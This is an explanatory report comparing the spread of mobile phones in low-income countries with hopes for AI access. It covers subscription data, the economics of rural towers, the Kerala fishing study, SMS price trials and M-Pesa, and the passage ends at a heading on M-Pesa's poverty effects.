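# Mobile phones as basic infrastructure in low-income countries, and what they suggest about access to AI

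## What the comparison between phones and AI claims

Mobile phones are the most widely available modern infrastructure in many low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), the World Bank's term for all countries below its high-income group. In Africa, more people have access to a phone than to electricity or improved sanitation, according to *Leapfrogging*, an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank. In places with few banks, clinics or ambulances, people also use phones to send money, get health advice and call for help. Many economists, journalists and technology companies expect AI to spread the same way, because it can run on phones that people already own.

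### What was missing, and how fast phones arrived

Africa had about 8.2 million landlines in 1998 and only 2.4 million more ten years later, according to *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (Aker and Mbiti, 2010). A landline needs a wire along the road and another into each house, which is expensive where roads are bad and people live far apart. Existing lines often failed. Kenyan firms in a World Bank survey reported waiting an average of 100 days for a line and then losing service on 36 days a year. Most paid a bribe to get connected, on average $117 in a country where GDP per head was $780.

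Other services were just as scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa had five bank branches per 100,000 people around 2020, according to an article on the website of Digital Planet, a Tufts University research programme. Kenya had one doctor for every 4,425 people and Brazil had one for every 467, according to *Chatbots for the bottom 4bn* (2024), an article in The Economist on whether AI could transform life in developing countries.

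Sub-Saharan Africa had 1.7 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000, 12 in 2005, 44 in 2010, 73 in 2015, 81 in 2020 and 90 in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions* series. The number of landlines per person hardly changed. Africa's least developed countries had 0.48 per 100 people in 2000 and 0.82 in 2010, according to *Fixed telephone lines* from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecoms agency. The data-journalism site The Outlier (2024) gives 0.6 across sub-Saharan Africa in 2022. The World Bank's *Internet users* series shows internet use growing from 25 users per 100 people in 2019 to 37 in 2023, still well below mobile subscriptions.

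Most of the rise in subscriptions came between 2005 and 2015. For about a decade before that, phones were a luxury. The Economist's correspondent remembers renting one in Congo around the turn of the century for a daily price equal to several months of a typical local income. In 1999 Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, projected that the whole country would have three million mobile subscribers by 2020. By 2009 Safaricom alone had over 14 million.

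"Near-universal" fairly describes the number of subscriptions but overstates phone ownership, because many users carry two or three SIM cards to get the best price on each network. The Outlier cites 489 million individual subscribers in sub-Saharan Africa in 2022, or 43% of the population, when there were 89 subscriptions per 100 people. Because people share phones, more people can use one than own one. Aker and Mbiti found that in Kenya in 2009, 47% of people owned a phone but 80% could use one.

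An operator is a company licensed to run a mobile network in a country. A feature phone is a cheap phone for calls, texts and simple menus, with little or no internet use, while a smartphone runs apps and opens web pages. Both can use USSD, the short text menus that appear when someone dials a code such as *123#. These menus work without an internet connection.

A phone network counts as infrastructure because many services depend on it and outsiders can build new ones on top. Aker and Mbiti describe farmers in northern Ghana who text to find out maize prices in Accra, over 1,000 kilometres away, and HIV patients in Malawi who get a daily reminder to take their medicine. The companies that put up the masts did not plan for pill reminders. M-Pesa, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, is the most famous of these additions. By the same standard, AI would become infrastructure once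 schools, clinics or payment services could no longer work properly without it. Heavy use alone, such as millions of pupils consulting a chatbot about homework, would only make it a popular product.

### The argument for AI, and the record of leapfrogging

The comparison mostly concerns AI assistants, general-purpose systems that answer questions in ordinary language by text or voice. *Chatbots for the bottom 4bn* moves from the handset in Congo to the 4 billion people in low- and lower-middle-income countries and gives three reasons for optimism about them. The technology is improving fast. It can spread fast, since users need only a smartphone, which many already have. And poor countries are so short of teachers, doctors, engineers and managers that a tool that made those they have more productive would do a lot of good. The Economist's *AI holds tantalising promise for the emerging world*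 (2024), an editorial from the same month, adds that inventions of the early 20th century took more than 50 years to reach most countries, but AI can avoid that delay because the phones are already there.

The Financial Times' *Can AI help Africa close the development gap?* (October 2024) reports the same argument, usually called leapfrogging. The World Bank took up the argument in August 2026, when its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* said that AI could bring a century's progress in a decade if governments act quickly on power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing countries need neither large models nor big data centres to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

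"Leapfrogging" has two meanings that are easily confused. In the narrow sense, a country adopts a newer technology without first building the older one. In the wide sense, which the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay takes from a World Bank study, it makes "a quick jump in economic development". Phones clearly allowed countries to leapfrog in the narrow sense, but it is much harder to show that they did so in the wide sense. Aker and Mbiti, writing near the height of the boom, found gains for farm and labour markets in particular countries, but called the evidence "still somewhat limited" and warned that phones were no "silver bullet" without public investment. A century's progress in a decade would be leapfrogging in the wide sense, so the rapid spread of phones is only weak evidence for it.

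Sceptics also point to the track record, in which phones are the usual example of success and there are few others. Even The Economist's editorial concedes that many technologies, including online courses, brought poorer countries more hype than growth. Google used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet service, then abandoned them. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts, whose team ranks African countries by how well they turn digital technology into development, says much of the promise remains unfulfilled. The other successes people cite, chiefly mobile money and pay-as-you-go solar power, took payments over phones, so they seem to be offshoots of the phone's success.

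The Institute for Security Studies judges that even mobile phones only partly leapfrogged fixed lines, and businesses still generally need the speed and reliability of a fixed line. Low-income countries have 0.6 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 39 in high-income countries, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025).

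Some critics think AI is an especially poor candidate. In a 2026 Financial Times interview, summarised by AI Directory, the Kenyan scientist Rose Mutiso said that AI differs from phones because it needs so much reliable electricity and so many data centres, and Africa has around 1% of the world's data centre capacity. Gill would presumably reply that countries can use data centres elsewhere. That answers the point about capacity but leaves open who controls the service and how much access costs. The Economist has also become more pessimistic. Its later article *AI Developments Could Leave Africa Behind* retells the phone story and then says that Africa is being left behind on AI.

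The track record is a reason for caution, but because it consists of examples rather than a count, it does not show how much caution is warranted. A sceptic who made the same argument in 1999 would have been wrong about phones. A more useful question is what made phones the exception, and whether AI has the same features.

### Four claims that evidence can check

The comparison bundles together four claims:

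1. AI will be cheap enough for people on low incomes, or for whoever pays on their behalf.
2. It will reach people through devices they already own.
3. It will be useful even where institutions such as clinics, schools and banks are missing.
4. Somebody will find it worthwhile to provide.

**Cost.** In 2010 the cheapest handset in Kenya cost half the average monthly income. People bought phones anyway, helped by airtime sold in small prepaid amounts, because the alternative was often worse. In Niger a two-minute call could replace a market trip of two to four hours, and Aker and Mbiti estimate that phones halved the cost of finding out a price. So "cheap enough" has to mean cheap compared with what the person would otherwise do. An AI developer pays once to train a model and then pays for the computing behind every answer (the inference cost). The optimism in The Economist's article depends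 on training getting cheaper, but for a service with millions of users the cost of each answer may matter more. Tonee Ndungu, a Kenyan entrepreneur with a chatbot for schoolchildren, predicted that his cost per child would fall from $3.50 a month to about 15 cents if half a million joined. That can happen only if each extra child adds no more than about 15 cents a month to the bill.

Owning a mobile phone does not always mean owning one that can run an AI app. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, cites ITU data for 2023 in which 63% of Africans owned a mobile phone and 37% used the internet. Our World in Data's *Share of the population using the Internet* (2025) explains that the ITU counts anyone who has gone online in the past three months, on any device, so even 37% is a lenient figure. Many of the people offline live within range of a mobile internet signal,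 which researchers call the usage gap. The Center proposes running chatbots over SMS, which reaches feature phones. That would make it much more plausible that the phones people already own can give them access to AI, but the service would have no voice or pictures, and users would have to be able to read.

**Usefulness without institutions.** A phone call needs little more than someone at the other end, but advice about a symptom often needs a pharmacy with the drug in stock. The AI tools in The Economist's examples help a limited health system do more. mDaktari, a Kenyan health service, was testing a chatbot with 380 of its 29,000 clients. The software collected symptoms and drafted a reply, which a clinician, often a nurse, had to approve before it went out. A midwife at a rural Kenyan facility with no doctor used an AI-powered scanner that shows whether a baby is in the breech position,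 but a woman with a dangerous pregnancy still needs a hospital. Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, likewise argues for AI as help for existing workers, not a replacement for them. That claim is more modest than saying AI can be useful without institutions, and more believable. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* also says that importing AI tools is not enough and that countries must adapt them to local languages and institutions.

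Private companies built much of Africa's mobile network. Tsado (2025), in *Africa's AI Opportunity*, describes a $400 million investment in the operator MTN that returned 44 times the money, and argues that investors are about to miss a bigger chance in AI. Tsado's company sells access to AI chips in Africa, so this is partly a sales pitch, but mobile operators did serve poor customers because those customers paid them. Each new subscriber also gave the existing ones another person to call, whereas a chatbot is no more useful to its user when the neighbours sign up. It is also far less clear where the revenue from AI would come from. Ndungu planned to give his apps away at first and charge for extras later, and many similar projects use free models from rich countries, sometimes with money from charities such as the Gates Foundation. A donor can keep a pilot going for years without anyone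 finding out whether it would make money.

Meeting one of these claims can also make another harder to meet. Moving a chatbot to SMS widens its reach, but somebody has to pay for the texts. Having a nurse check every answer makes the advice safer but the service more expensive. All four claims therefore need to hold for the same service in the same place.

### Which poor countries

Much of the evidence on "low-income" settings comes from Kenya, India and Bangladesh, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. Brazil, another of The Economist's examples, is richer still. India has 790 million mobile broadband users, a universal digital identity system and a very cheap instant payment system. An AI company cannot assume that other countries have any of these.

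Low-income countries had 70 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2025, according to the ITU, compared with 92 in Africa as a whole and 142 in high-income countries. The gap in internet use is far wider. In low-income countries 23% of people are online, compared with 94% in high-income ones, according to the ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*. Phone networks can still spread widely in a poor country. Aker and Mbiti's *Africa Calling* describes Niger, where more than 60% of people have mobile service although there are only two landlines per thousand. The city of Zinder, with some 200,000 residents, has kiosks full of prepaid phone cards but no cash machines. Calls and texts worked in Niger, but an AI app that does well on smartphones in Nairobi may not work there.

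## How mobile networks reached people with little money

Mobile operators in poor countries made money, mostly without subsidy, from customers who spent a couple of dollars a month. Radio made each extra customer cheap to serve. Operators also learned to sell calls to people who had no bank account, no steady income and often no phone of their own.

### Selling calls to people without much cash

A landline company recovers the cost of wiring a house only if the household keeps paying its bill, while a mobile tower can serve anyone within range. *Accelerating Rural Connectivity* (Sibthorpe 2022), a report for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, gives a claimed radius of 12 kilometres for a traditional 60-metre tower, or an area of about 450 square kilometres. Once the tower is up, each new customer costs the operator little more than a SIM card until the network gets crowded.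 AI services have less of this advantage because each use adds computing costs.

For decades, a single state company ran the phone service in most African countries, so it couldn't lose customers to a competitor, however long they waited for a line. In the 1990s, governments began licensing competing mobile operators. Nigeria had roughly half a million landlines for more than 120 million people when it auctioned mobile licences in 2001, and by 2010 it had over 80 million mobile subscriptions. Ethiopia, which kept its monopoly until 2022, had about 8 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2010, while neighbouring Kenya had about 60. Ethiopia was also poorer and more rural, so the monopoly probably explains only part of the gap.

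Prepaid airtime is calling credit that people buy in advance, with no contract. The operator has the money before anyone makes a call, so it needs no credit checks, bills or debt collectors. A customer can buy a few minutes of calls after a good day at the market and nothing the following week. Operators sold the credit on scratch cards, and later by electronic transfer, in amounts well below a dollar.

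In most of these countries, receiving a call was free. The caller's operator paid the recipient's operator a fee for each minute, so a woman who rarely bought airtime still brought in revenue whenever her son rang from the city. People with no credit would ring once and hang up as a signal to call back. India charged for incoming calls until 2003, which made owning a phone a risk for anyone on a tight budget.

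Second-hand and shared handsets lowered the starting cost further. In Bangladesh, women bought mobile phones with loans from Grameen Bank, a lender to the poor, and sold calls to their neighbours by the minute, so the operator got a whole village's calls from one handset.

People bought airtime from kiosks and small shops, which earned a commission and saved operators the cost of opening branches. Many of these sellers later became mobile money agents, and some operators now sell AI access through airtime. A pilot in Karenga, a remote district of Uganda, showed how much the sellers matter. When five new sites began operating there, many residents had old SIM cards that no longer worked, and the nearest agent who could replace them was about 70 kilometres away. Revenue rose sharply after the operator, MTN, recruited and trained agents in the villages, according to Sibthorpe.

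### What a rural tower has to earn

A tower breaks even when:

customers × monthly revenue per customer × 12 − taxes and fees = yearly running costs + yearly capital cost

This illustrative example combines published figures with assumptions. In 2019, the trade publication TowerXchange gave a rule of thumb of $100,000 for the cost of installing a typical tower, and described rural sites where customers spend around $2 a month or less. Suppose the operator repays the $100,000 over ten years at 15% interest, which costs about $20,000 a year. Suppose also that taxes, licence fees and sellers' commissions take 30% of revenue, and that running costs other than power are $12,000 a year.

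The cost of powering a tower depends on the site. A tower that runs on diesel day and night burns about 28,000 litres a year, according to *Rural renewal* (Hatt and Kolta, 2024), a GSMA study of energy use by African operators. Diesel power costs three to four times as much as grid power, according to the same study. If diesel is assumed to cost $1 a litre, powering the tower would cost about $28,000 a year with diesel and about $8,000 with grid electricity.

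| Illustrative tower | Revenue after taxes and fees | Running costs | Capital cost | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 customers, grid power | $50,400 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,400 profit |
| 3,000 customers, diesel | $50,400 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $9,600 loss |
| 1,000 customers, grid power | $16,800 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $23,200 loss |
| 1,000 customers, diesel | $16,800 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $43,200 loss |

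On these numbers, a tower needs about 2,400 customers if it has grid power and about 3,600 if it runs on diesel. GSMA Intelligence's *Unlocking Rural Coverage* (2016) gives a similar estimate of around 3,000 daily users per site.

Diesel has other costs that are not in the table. Crews may have to visit remote sites as often as every ten days to replace fuel and filters, and tower companies estimate that thieves take up to 30% of their diesel. In the 45 African networks that Hatt and Kolta studied, 16% of sites had no grid connection and another 9% had an unreliable one.

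Low population density is a bigger financial problem than the lack of grid power. In the example, switching from the grid to diesel costs $20,000 a year, while losing two-thirds of the customers costs $33,600. GSMA Intelligence estimated that a remote site costs twice as much to run as an urban one and earns 95% less. Hatt and Kolta put the extra running cost at only 35–40%, but even then the revenue gap would make most remote sites unprofitable. Rural areas often have fewer than 100 people per square kilometre. GSMA Intelligence assumed that one mobile broadband site covers about 25 square kilometres, so a site in such an area would reach at most 2,500 people, fewer than the 3,000 daily users it needs.

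Sibthorpe describes two pilots, both with British aid money, that show how close real sites come to covering their costs. In the Karenga pilot, iSAT Africa built five small solar-powered sites for MTN. Together they earned about $9,000 a month, an average of $1,800 each. The projected five-year cost per site was £77,386 to £84,138, or roughly $1,600 to $1,750 a month at $1.25 to the pound. So the sites about covered their costs before tax, and MTN hired iSAT to keep running them commercially.

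The sites varied widely around the average, though. On a typical day, 699 people used the busiest Ugandan site and 127 used the quietest. If every user spent the same amount, the two busiest sites made a good profit and the other three lost money.

The second pilot did worse. NuRAN Wireless built seven sites for Vodafone in northern Ghana, which at first offered only 2G, enough for calls, texts and very slow internet. About 60% of local people had subscribed by the end of the first year, but the seven sites together earned only about $3,000 a month, or $430 each, while even the cheapest design cost about $840 a month at the same exchange rate. The revenue figure leaves out visitors, so it is probably too low. Still, the Ghanaian sites had almost four times as many daily users as the Ugandan ones and earned a third as much. The Ugandan sites had faster internet and handled a lot of mobile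 money, which may explain the difference. The number of people a tower covers is a poor guide to what it will earn.

Operators have several ways to make coverage profitable. They build in cities first, then move outwards as far as returns allow. A tower that loses money can still be worth having if it gives city customers more people to call. Solar power removes the fuel bill, and it kept the Ugandan sites supplied 99% of the time. Low-frequency radio travels further, so a base station at 700 MHz can cover up to ten times the area it would at 2.6 GHz, according to GSMA's *Spectrum and Rural Connectivity* (2026). Governments control those frequencies and often charge heavily for them.

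Operators can also share towers. In India, sharing saved them 40–50% of capital costs and 20–30% of running costs, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Rural coverage* (2015). Similar savings would cut each operator's yearly cost at the diesel tower in the example from $60,000 to about $41,000, so two operators with 3,000 customers each would both make a profit. If the area had only 3,000 customers in total and they split them evenly, both would lose money. Sharing therefore helps much more in places that could almost support two towers than in places that can barely support one.

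### Who built the networks, and with whose money

Regional companies built many of the networks. The Sudanese-born engineer Mo Ibrahim founded Celtel in 1998, and it ran networks in more than a dozen African countries by the time a Kuwaiti company bought it for $3.4 billion in 2005. MTN expanded north from South Africa. Safaricom grew out of Kenya's state phone company, and Britain's Vodafone bought 40% of Safaricom in 2000. Grameenphone, in Bangladesh, was a joint venture between the Norwegian operator Telenor and an affiliate of Grameen Bank.

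The mobile operators were businesses, but public money helped some of them start. Development finance institutions are government-backed investors that lend to companies or buy shares in them, usually in countries that commercial banks consider too risky. Unlike donors, they expect to get their money back. Two of them, the International Finance Corporation (the World Bank's private-sector arm) and Britain's CDC, backed both Celtel and Grameenphone.

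Chinese companies made network equipment and phones cheaper. Huawei and ZTE sold network gear across Africa, often with loans from Chinese state banks. According to Sibthorpe, Huawei's small rural 3G site costs £57,203 over five years, compared with £154,828 for a traditional tower, although the Huawei site covers a much smaller area. Transsion, which makes Tecno and Itel phones, became Africa's biggest phone seller with cheap handsets, including models that take two SIM cards.

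Many operators no longer own their towers. Specialist tower companies control 62% of the sites in Hatt and Kolta's sample and rent space on them to operators. According to the Telecom Infra Project's *Expanding Mobile Networks Deep into Africa*, Africa Mobile Networks builds rural sites at its own expense, so operators can expand without investing capital. NuRAN switched to a similar model after its Ghana pilot. It now raises money from development finance institutions, builds and runs the sites itself, and takes a share of the revenue.

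Governments set up universal service funds to subsidise service in unprofitable areas that operators would otherwise skip. The money typically comes from a small levy on each operator's revenue. Most of the funds have a weak record. A 2013 GSMA survey of 64 funds found that more than a third had never paid out anything and that over $11 billion was unspent. The GSMA has an interest in criticising the funds because its members pay the levies, but leaving that much money unspent is hard to defend.

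Ghana's fund was more active. For NuRAN's pilot, it got 96% of import taxes and duties waived, and it found and paid for the land. NuRAN had planned six sites and used the savings to build a seventh. But this help mainly lowered the cost of building the sites, and customers at those sites still spent very little each month.

### Why people paid for a bare call

Early customers paid a lot for a service that did little except connect calls. The best-known study of what they got in return is *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007). It surveyed 300 sardine-fishing crews at 15 beach markets in Kerala, on the coast of southern India, every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001. Crews at sea couldn't find out the price at other markets and could usually visit only one a day, so they sold at the nearest one. One Tuesday in January 1997, 11 fishermen at the Badagara market found no buyers and dumped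 their catch, while 27 buyers within 15 kilometres were about to leave without any fish. A boat that landed at Badagara that morning missed out on as much as 3,400 rupees (about $94) in profit.

Mobile service reached the northern coast in three stages, in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000. This let Jensen compare markets that had just got a signal with markets that did not yet have one. A change that affected the whole coast at once, such as a new state fisheries policy, would have shown up in both groups.

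Soon after phones arrived in each area, roughly a third of the crews started selling away from their local market, which none had done before. The standard deviation of prices across markets (a measure of how widely they differ) fell from 60–70% of the average price to 15% or less. The share of crews that failed to sell their fish on an average day fell from 5–8% to zero. Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average and consumers paid 4% less.

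A handset cost up to $100 at first, and choosing the right place to land a single catch could nearly pay for one. The largest boats bought phones first. Small boats without phones gained too, because the boats with phones went elsewhere on days when the local catch was big. But the buyers were not typical of the poor. Between 60% and 75% of crews ended up with phones, while fewer than 5% of the general population had one.

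Jensen also pointed out that phone companies served these fishermen because it was profitable, which made the service self-sustaining, "unlike most development projects". The World Bank's *Calling out poverty with mobile phones* quoted that argument approvingly. The argument holds for coastal cities, where the towers already had many other customers, but the Ghanaian pilot suggests it doesn't hold everywhere.

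*Information from Markets Near and Far* (Aker, 2010) found a smaller effect in Niger, where phone service spread between 2001 and 2006. Data on grain markets and traders showed that phones reduced price differences between pairs of markets by 10 to 16%, and by more where transport was expensive and a call could save a trip. Phones may have had a much larger effect on prices in Kerala partly because fish rots within a day, while grain keeps for months.

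Later researchers questioned how far the Kerala result applies elsewhere. Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, drew on 80 interviews they conducted on the same coast in 2012. They accepted that phones had made the markets more efficient but argued that north Kerala was a special case, because cooperatives and other lenders had left fishers unusually free to choose where they sold. In many fishing communities, a crew borrows from a buyer and must then sell to that buyer, so it can't act on news of a better price elsewhere. Jensen had noted that such ties would block the effect and reported that fishermen in his area did not have them. Srinivasan and Burrell's interviewees also valued phones for coordinating work, keeping up trading relationships and getting help in emergencies, which are benefits that fish prices don't measure.

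Steyn (2016) is much harsher in *A Critique of the Claims About Mobile Phones and Kerala Fisherman*. Steyn objects that Jensen measured prices only between 7:30 and 8:00 in the morning, when some markets sell fish until 11:00 or later, and that he generalised from one stretch of coast to the whole developing world. The first objection is weak. Steyn did the fieldwork in 2014, long after Jensen's survey ended, and Jensen reports that most markets closed at 8:00 at the time of his survey and that other time slots gave similar results. It is also hard to think of another cause that would have brought prices together three times, each time just after the phones arrived. The objection to generalising is stronger, and Srinivasan and Burrell's interviews support it.

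If phones were valuable because they gave farmers price information, texting prices to farmers should also have helped. Some trials of free messages raised the prices farmers received. In Peru, Nakasone found that farmers who got detailed prices for six regional markets sold their crops for 13–14% more. In Guinea-Bissau, Álvarez Pereira, Schinaia and colleagues (2025) found that weekly updates also raised cashew growers' sale prices, apparently by improving their bargaining position with buyers. In Ghana, Nyarko (2022), in *Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and 'Bargaining Spillovers'*, found a 9% gain in the first year for yams, which farmers usually sell by haggling, but no effect on other crops.

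Elsewhere the messages made little difference to income. Camacho and Conover (2019), in *The impact of receiving SMS price and weather information*, tested texts on 500 small farmers in Colombia. The farmers knew more about market prices and lost less of their crop, according to the trial's earlier working paper, *The Impact of Receiving Price and Climate Information in the Agricultural Sector* (2011), but they did not sell at significantly better prices.

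The clearest test of a commercial service took place in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Reuters Market Light sent subscribers 75 to 100 texts a month with prices, weather forecasts and farming advice, for about $1.50. J-PAL's *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers* describes a trial in which researchers offered the service free for a year to farmers in some of 100 villages. Only 59% of these farmers activated it. Overall, the service had no effect on the prices farmers received, their crop losses or how they farmed, although young farmers who subscribed got about 6% more for their crops. Most farmers sold at one nearby wholesale market, so they had little opportunity to shop around.

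Three years after the launch, only 0.4% of the state's farmers had paid to subscribe to the service. After the trial, the World Bank dropped a plan to provide phone-based price information to all of India's agricultural advisers. A Kerala fisherman with a phone could call several buyers, haggle and agree a sale before reaching the shore, whereas the texts gave farmers prices but no buyer and no way to ask questions. An AI assistant falls somewhere in between, since it can answer questions but cannot buy the crop.

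## Mobile money: banking without bank branches

Mobile money is money in an account tied to a phone number. Customers do not need a bank account to send it by phone or swap it for cash at a nearby shop. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, an annual GSMA survey, reports that there were 347 such services in 102 countries in 2025 (Storchi, 2026). Sub-Saharan Africa relies on them most. About 40% of adults there have a mobile money account, and 20% have no other kind.

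Kenya's M-Pesa, launched in 2007, is the best test of whether phones brought leapfrogging in the wide sense, because economists have tried to measure whether it reduced poverty. The results are more mixed than M-Pesa's reputation suggests.

### One transfer, from cash to cash

Suppose a woman in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $13 in 2009) to her father in a village 200 kilometres away. Money sent to relatives travelled roughly that distance on average in a household survey reported in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014). Early on, M-Pesa charged nothing for deposits, 30 shillings to send money, and 1–2% of the amount to withdraw it.

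1. The daughter goes to an agent, a shopkeeper who swaps cash for mobile money and back for a commission. She hands over 1,050 shillings in cash, and the agent sends 1,050 shillings of electronic money (e-money) from the shop's M-Pesa account to hers.
2. She opens the M-Pesa menu on her phone and enters her father's number, the amount (1,020 shillings) and her PIN. Safaricom, the operator, moves the money to his account and takes its 30-shilling fee. Both of them get a text to confirm it. The menu works on a feature phone, and many services elsewhere use USSD instead.
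3. The father shows his ID to an agent in the village and asks for 1,000 shillings. He sends that amount in e-money to the agent, who gives him the cash. Safaricom takes the remaining 20 shillings as a fee and shares its fees with the agents.

The whole transfer costs 50 shillings, or 5%. People in Jack and Suri's survey reported paying about 51 shillings on average for an M-Pesa transfer, compared with 145 to send cash with a bus driver or courier and 184 to use the postal bank. Taking the money in person would have cost at least 400 shillings in bus fares each way. Cash sent by bus was also slow and sometimes stolen.

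No banknotes travel from Nairobi to the village. Instead, the two agents end up with different mixes of cash and e-money. If each starts with 20,000 shillings of both, the transfer changes their holdings like this:

| | Nairobi agent: cash | Nairobi agent: e-money | Village agent: cash | Village agent: e-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| After the deposit | 21,050 | 18,950 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
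| After the withdrawal | 21,050 | 18,950 | 19,000 | 21,000 |

Real money in a bank backs the e-money. Before agents can take deposits, they have to buy e-money from Safaricom, which puts the payment in a trust account at a commercial bank. The daughter's deposit does not change the trust account's balance, because the agent has already paid for the e-money she receives.

A trust account is meant to keep customers' money separate from the operator's, so that creditors cannot take it if the operator goes bankrupt. It does not protect customers if the bank fails, so it is safer to use several banks, and Safaricom used three. Kenya's central bank limited each customer's account to 50,000 shillings (about $670), and customers earned no interest.

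### How agents run short of float

An agent's float is the stock of cash and e-money needed to serve customers. Every deposit turns some of the agent's e-money into cash, and every withdrawal does the opposite. In the example, the Nairobi agent could take 19 deposits of 1,050 shillings before having too little e-money for another. The village agent would run out of cash after 20 withdrawals of 1,000 shillings, though neither agent would have lost any money.

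Agents in Jack and Suri's survey averaged ten transactions a day, so two days of transactions in one direction would be enough to cause these shortages. This is common because workers in cities send money to villages, and send more when school fees are due or a holiday is coming.

To fix the imbalance, the Nairobi agent takes cash to a bank and buys more e-money. The village agent sells e-money for cash, and may have to close the shop for half a day and carry the banknotes home on a bus. A bigger float would mean fewer trips but tie up more money. New agents already had to buy about $1,200 of e-money, well over Kenya's annual GDP per head at the time.

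Of nearly 7,700 agents surveyed in 2010, 31% ran out of e-money at least once a fortnight and 16% ran out of cash that often. More than half said they never ran out of e-money, and three-quarters said they never ran out of cash. A shortage matters less if there is another agent nearby, which a village with a single agent doesn't have. In late 2008 the second-nearest agent was 84% further away than the nearest one, and by early 2010 it was 41% further.

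### Why M-Pesa took off in Kenya

According to Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, M-Pesa began with £1 million in aid from the UK's Department for International Development to Vodafone, Safaricom's part-owner. Vodafone also contributed its own money. The original idea was to offer small loans by phone, but most customers were soon more interested in sending money to each other. Safaricom launched M-Pesa as a transfer service in March 2007, and customers' fees paid for it after that.

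Kenya had no law designed for a phone company that held the public's money. The Central Bank of Kenya let Safaricom offer mobile money without a banking licence, provided that customers' money stayed in trust. It stood by that decision when commercial banks complained.

Safaricom also had 78% of Kenya's mobile market in 2010, which helped M-Pesa because a payment service is of little use until the people you want to pay can use it. M-Pesa users could also send money to people on rival networks, who could collect it as cash for a higher fee. Airtime sellers gave Safaricom a head start in recruiting agents, and about three-quarters of agents mainly sold phones or Safaricom products. There was plenty of demand for sending money because many families had somebody working far from home.

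By April 2011, M-Pesa had about 14 million accounts, equal in number to roughly 70% of Kenyan adults. It had 28,000 agents, while all of Kenya's banks together had about 1,000 branches.

Kenya had all of these advantages at once, so its success alone cannot show which were essential. Countries that lacked some of them are more informative.

### Nigeria, South Africa and India

Nigeria should have been a good market for mobile money because it had a large population and too few bank branches. But its central bank did not let mobile operators run the services. It licensed banks and payment companies instead, which lacked the operators' customers and airtime sellers. The central bank began to open the market to operators' subsidiaries in 2018. Nigeria had 83,500 registered agents that year and 1.3 million by 2022, according to Storchi, who attributes the growth to looser licensing rules. A national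 programme was also recruiting agents at the time, so the rules may not explain all of the growth. Tanzania let non-banks issue e-money much earlier, and went from 2,757 agents in 2008 to 280,675 in 2016.

A new technology is much harder to establish where the old one already works. In South Africa, Vodacom and MTN launched mobile money services but later closed them. Suri and Jack (2016) point out in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* that running costs were high and many potential customers already had bank accounts. In Kenya, M-Pesa's main competition was sending cash with bus drivers and keeping savings at home.

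India built a public payment system around its banks. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, lets people use any approved app to send money instantly from an account at one bank to an account at another. The National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company owned by banks and overseen by the central bank, runs it. The money stays in ordinary bank accounts, so UPI needs no separate e-money or trust account.

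UPI users need a bank account, which many poor Indians did not have. From 2014 the government had banks open hundreds of millions of free basic accounts, and the national digital identity system made it cheap to check customers' identities. India therefore brought people into banks first and then made payments easy, rather than leapfrogging banks.

In August 2025, UPI handled 20 billion transactions worth 24.85 trillion rupees (about $280 billion), according to figures Storchi cites. All the world's mobile money services together averaged about 10 billion transactions worth $175 billion a month that year.

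UPI costs its users almost nothing, partly because the government subsidises it and stops banks from charging shops for most payments. Although UPI is a public system, two private apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle most of its payments, which gives those companies a lot of power. UPI would also be hard to copy quickly in a country where banks serve only a small part of the population, which is where M-Pesa's model has its biggest advantage.

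### Getting through a bad month

The strongest evidence of M-Pesa's benefits concerns emergencies. A family that loses a harvest or faces a hospital bill often asks relatives for help, and M-Pesa made that help cheaper and faster to send. To test whether this made a measurable difference, Jack and Suri interviewed 2,282 households twice between late 2008 and early 2010, as the share with an M-Pesa user rose from 43% to 70%. In each round, at least half of the households reported a recent setback, most often an illness.

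In simplified form, they estimated:

consumption = γ × setback + μ × M-Pesa user + β × (setback × M-Pesa user) + other factors

Here γ is the effect of a setback on households without M-Pesa, and γ + β is the effect on households with M-Pesa. If M-Pesa protected its users completely, γ + β would be zero.

After a setback, consumption fell by about 7% in households without M-Pesa, while the change in households with it was too small to distinguish from zero. Users were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money from others after a setback, and the money came from a wider circle of people. The benefit was clearest among the poorest 60% of households. Richer households could probably cope before M-Pesa existed.

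M-Pesa users were also better educated and more likely to have bank accounts, which could have helped them cope with setbacks anyway. To account for this, Jack and Suri allowed the effect of a setback to vary with education, occupation, bank use and phone ownership. They also repeated the analysis using how close a household was to agents instead of whether it chose to use M-Pesa. Both approaches gave similar results. In data from rural Kenya collected before M-Pesa arrived, households in places that later gained many agents were no better at coping than others.

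Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the main result, but could not establish whether the benefit differed between towns and rural areas. The finding looks solid because the drop in consumption, the extra money received and the older data all fit the same explanation, though M-Pesa users may still have had some unmeasured advantage, such as more helpful relatives.

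### The claim that 194,000 households left poverty

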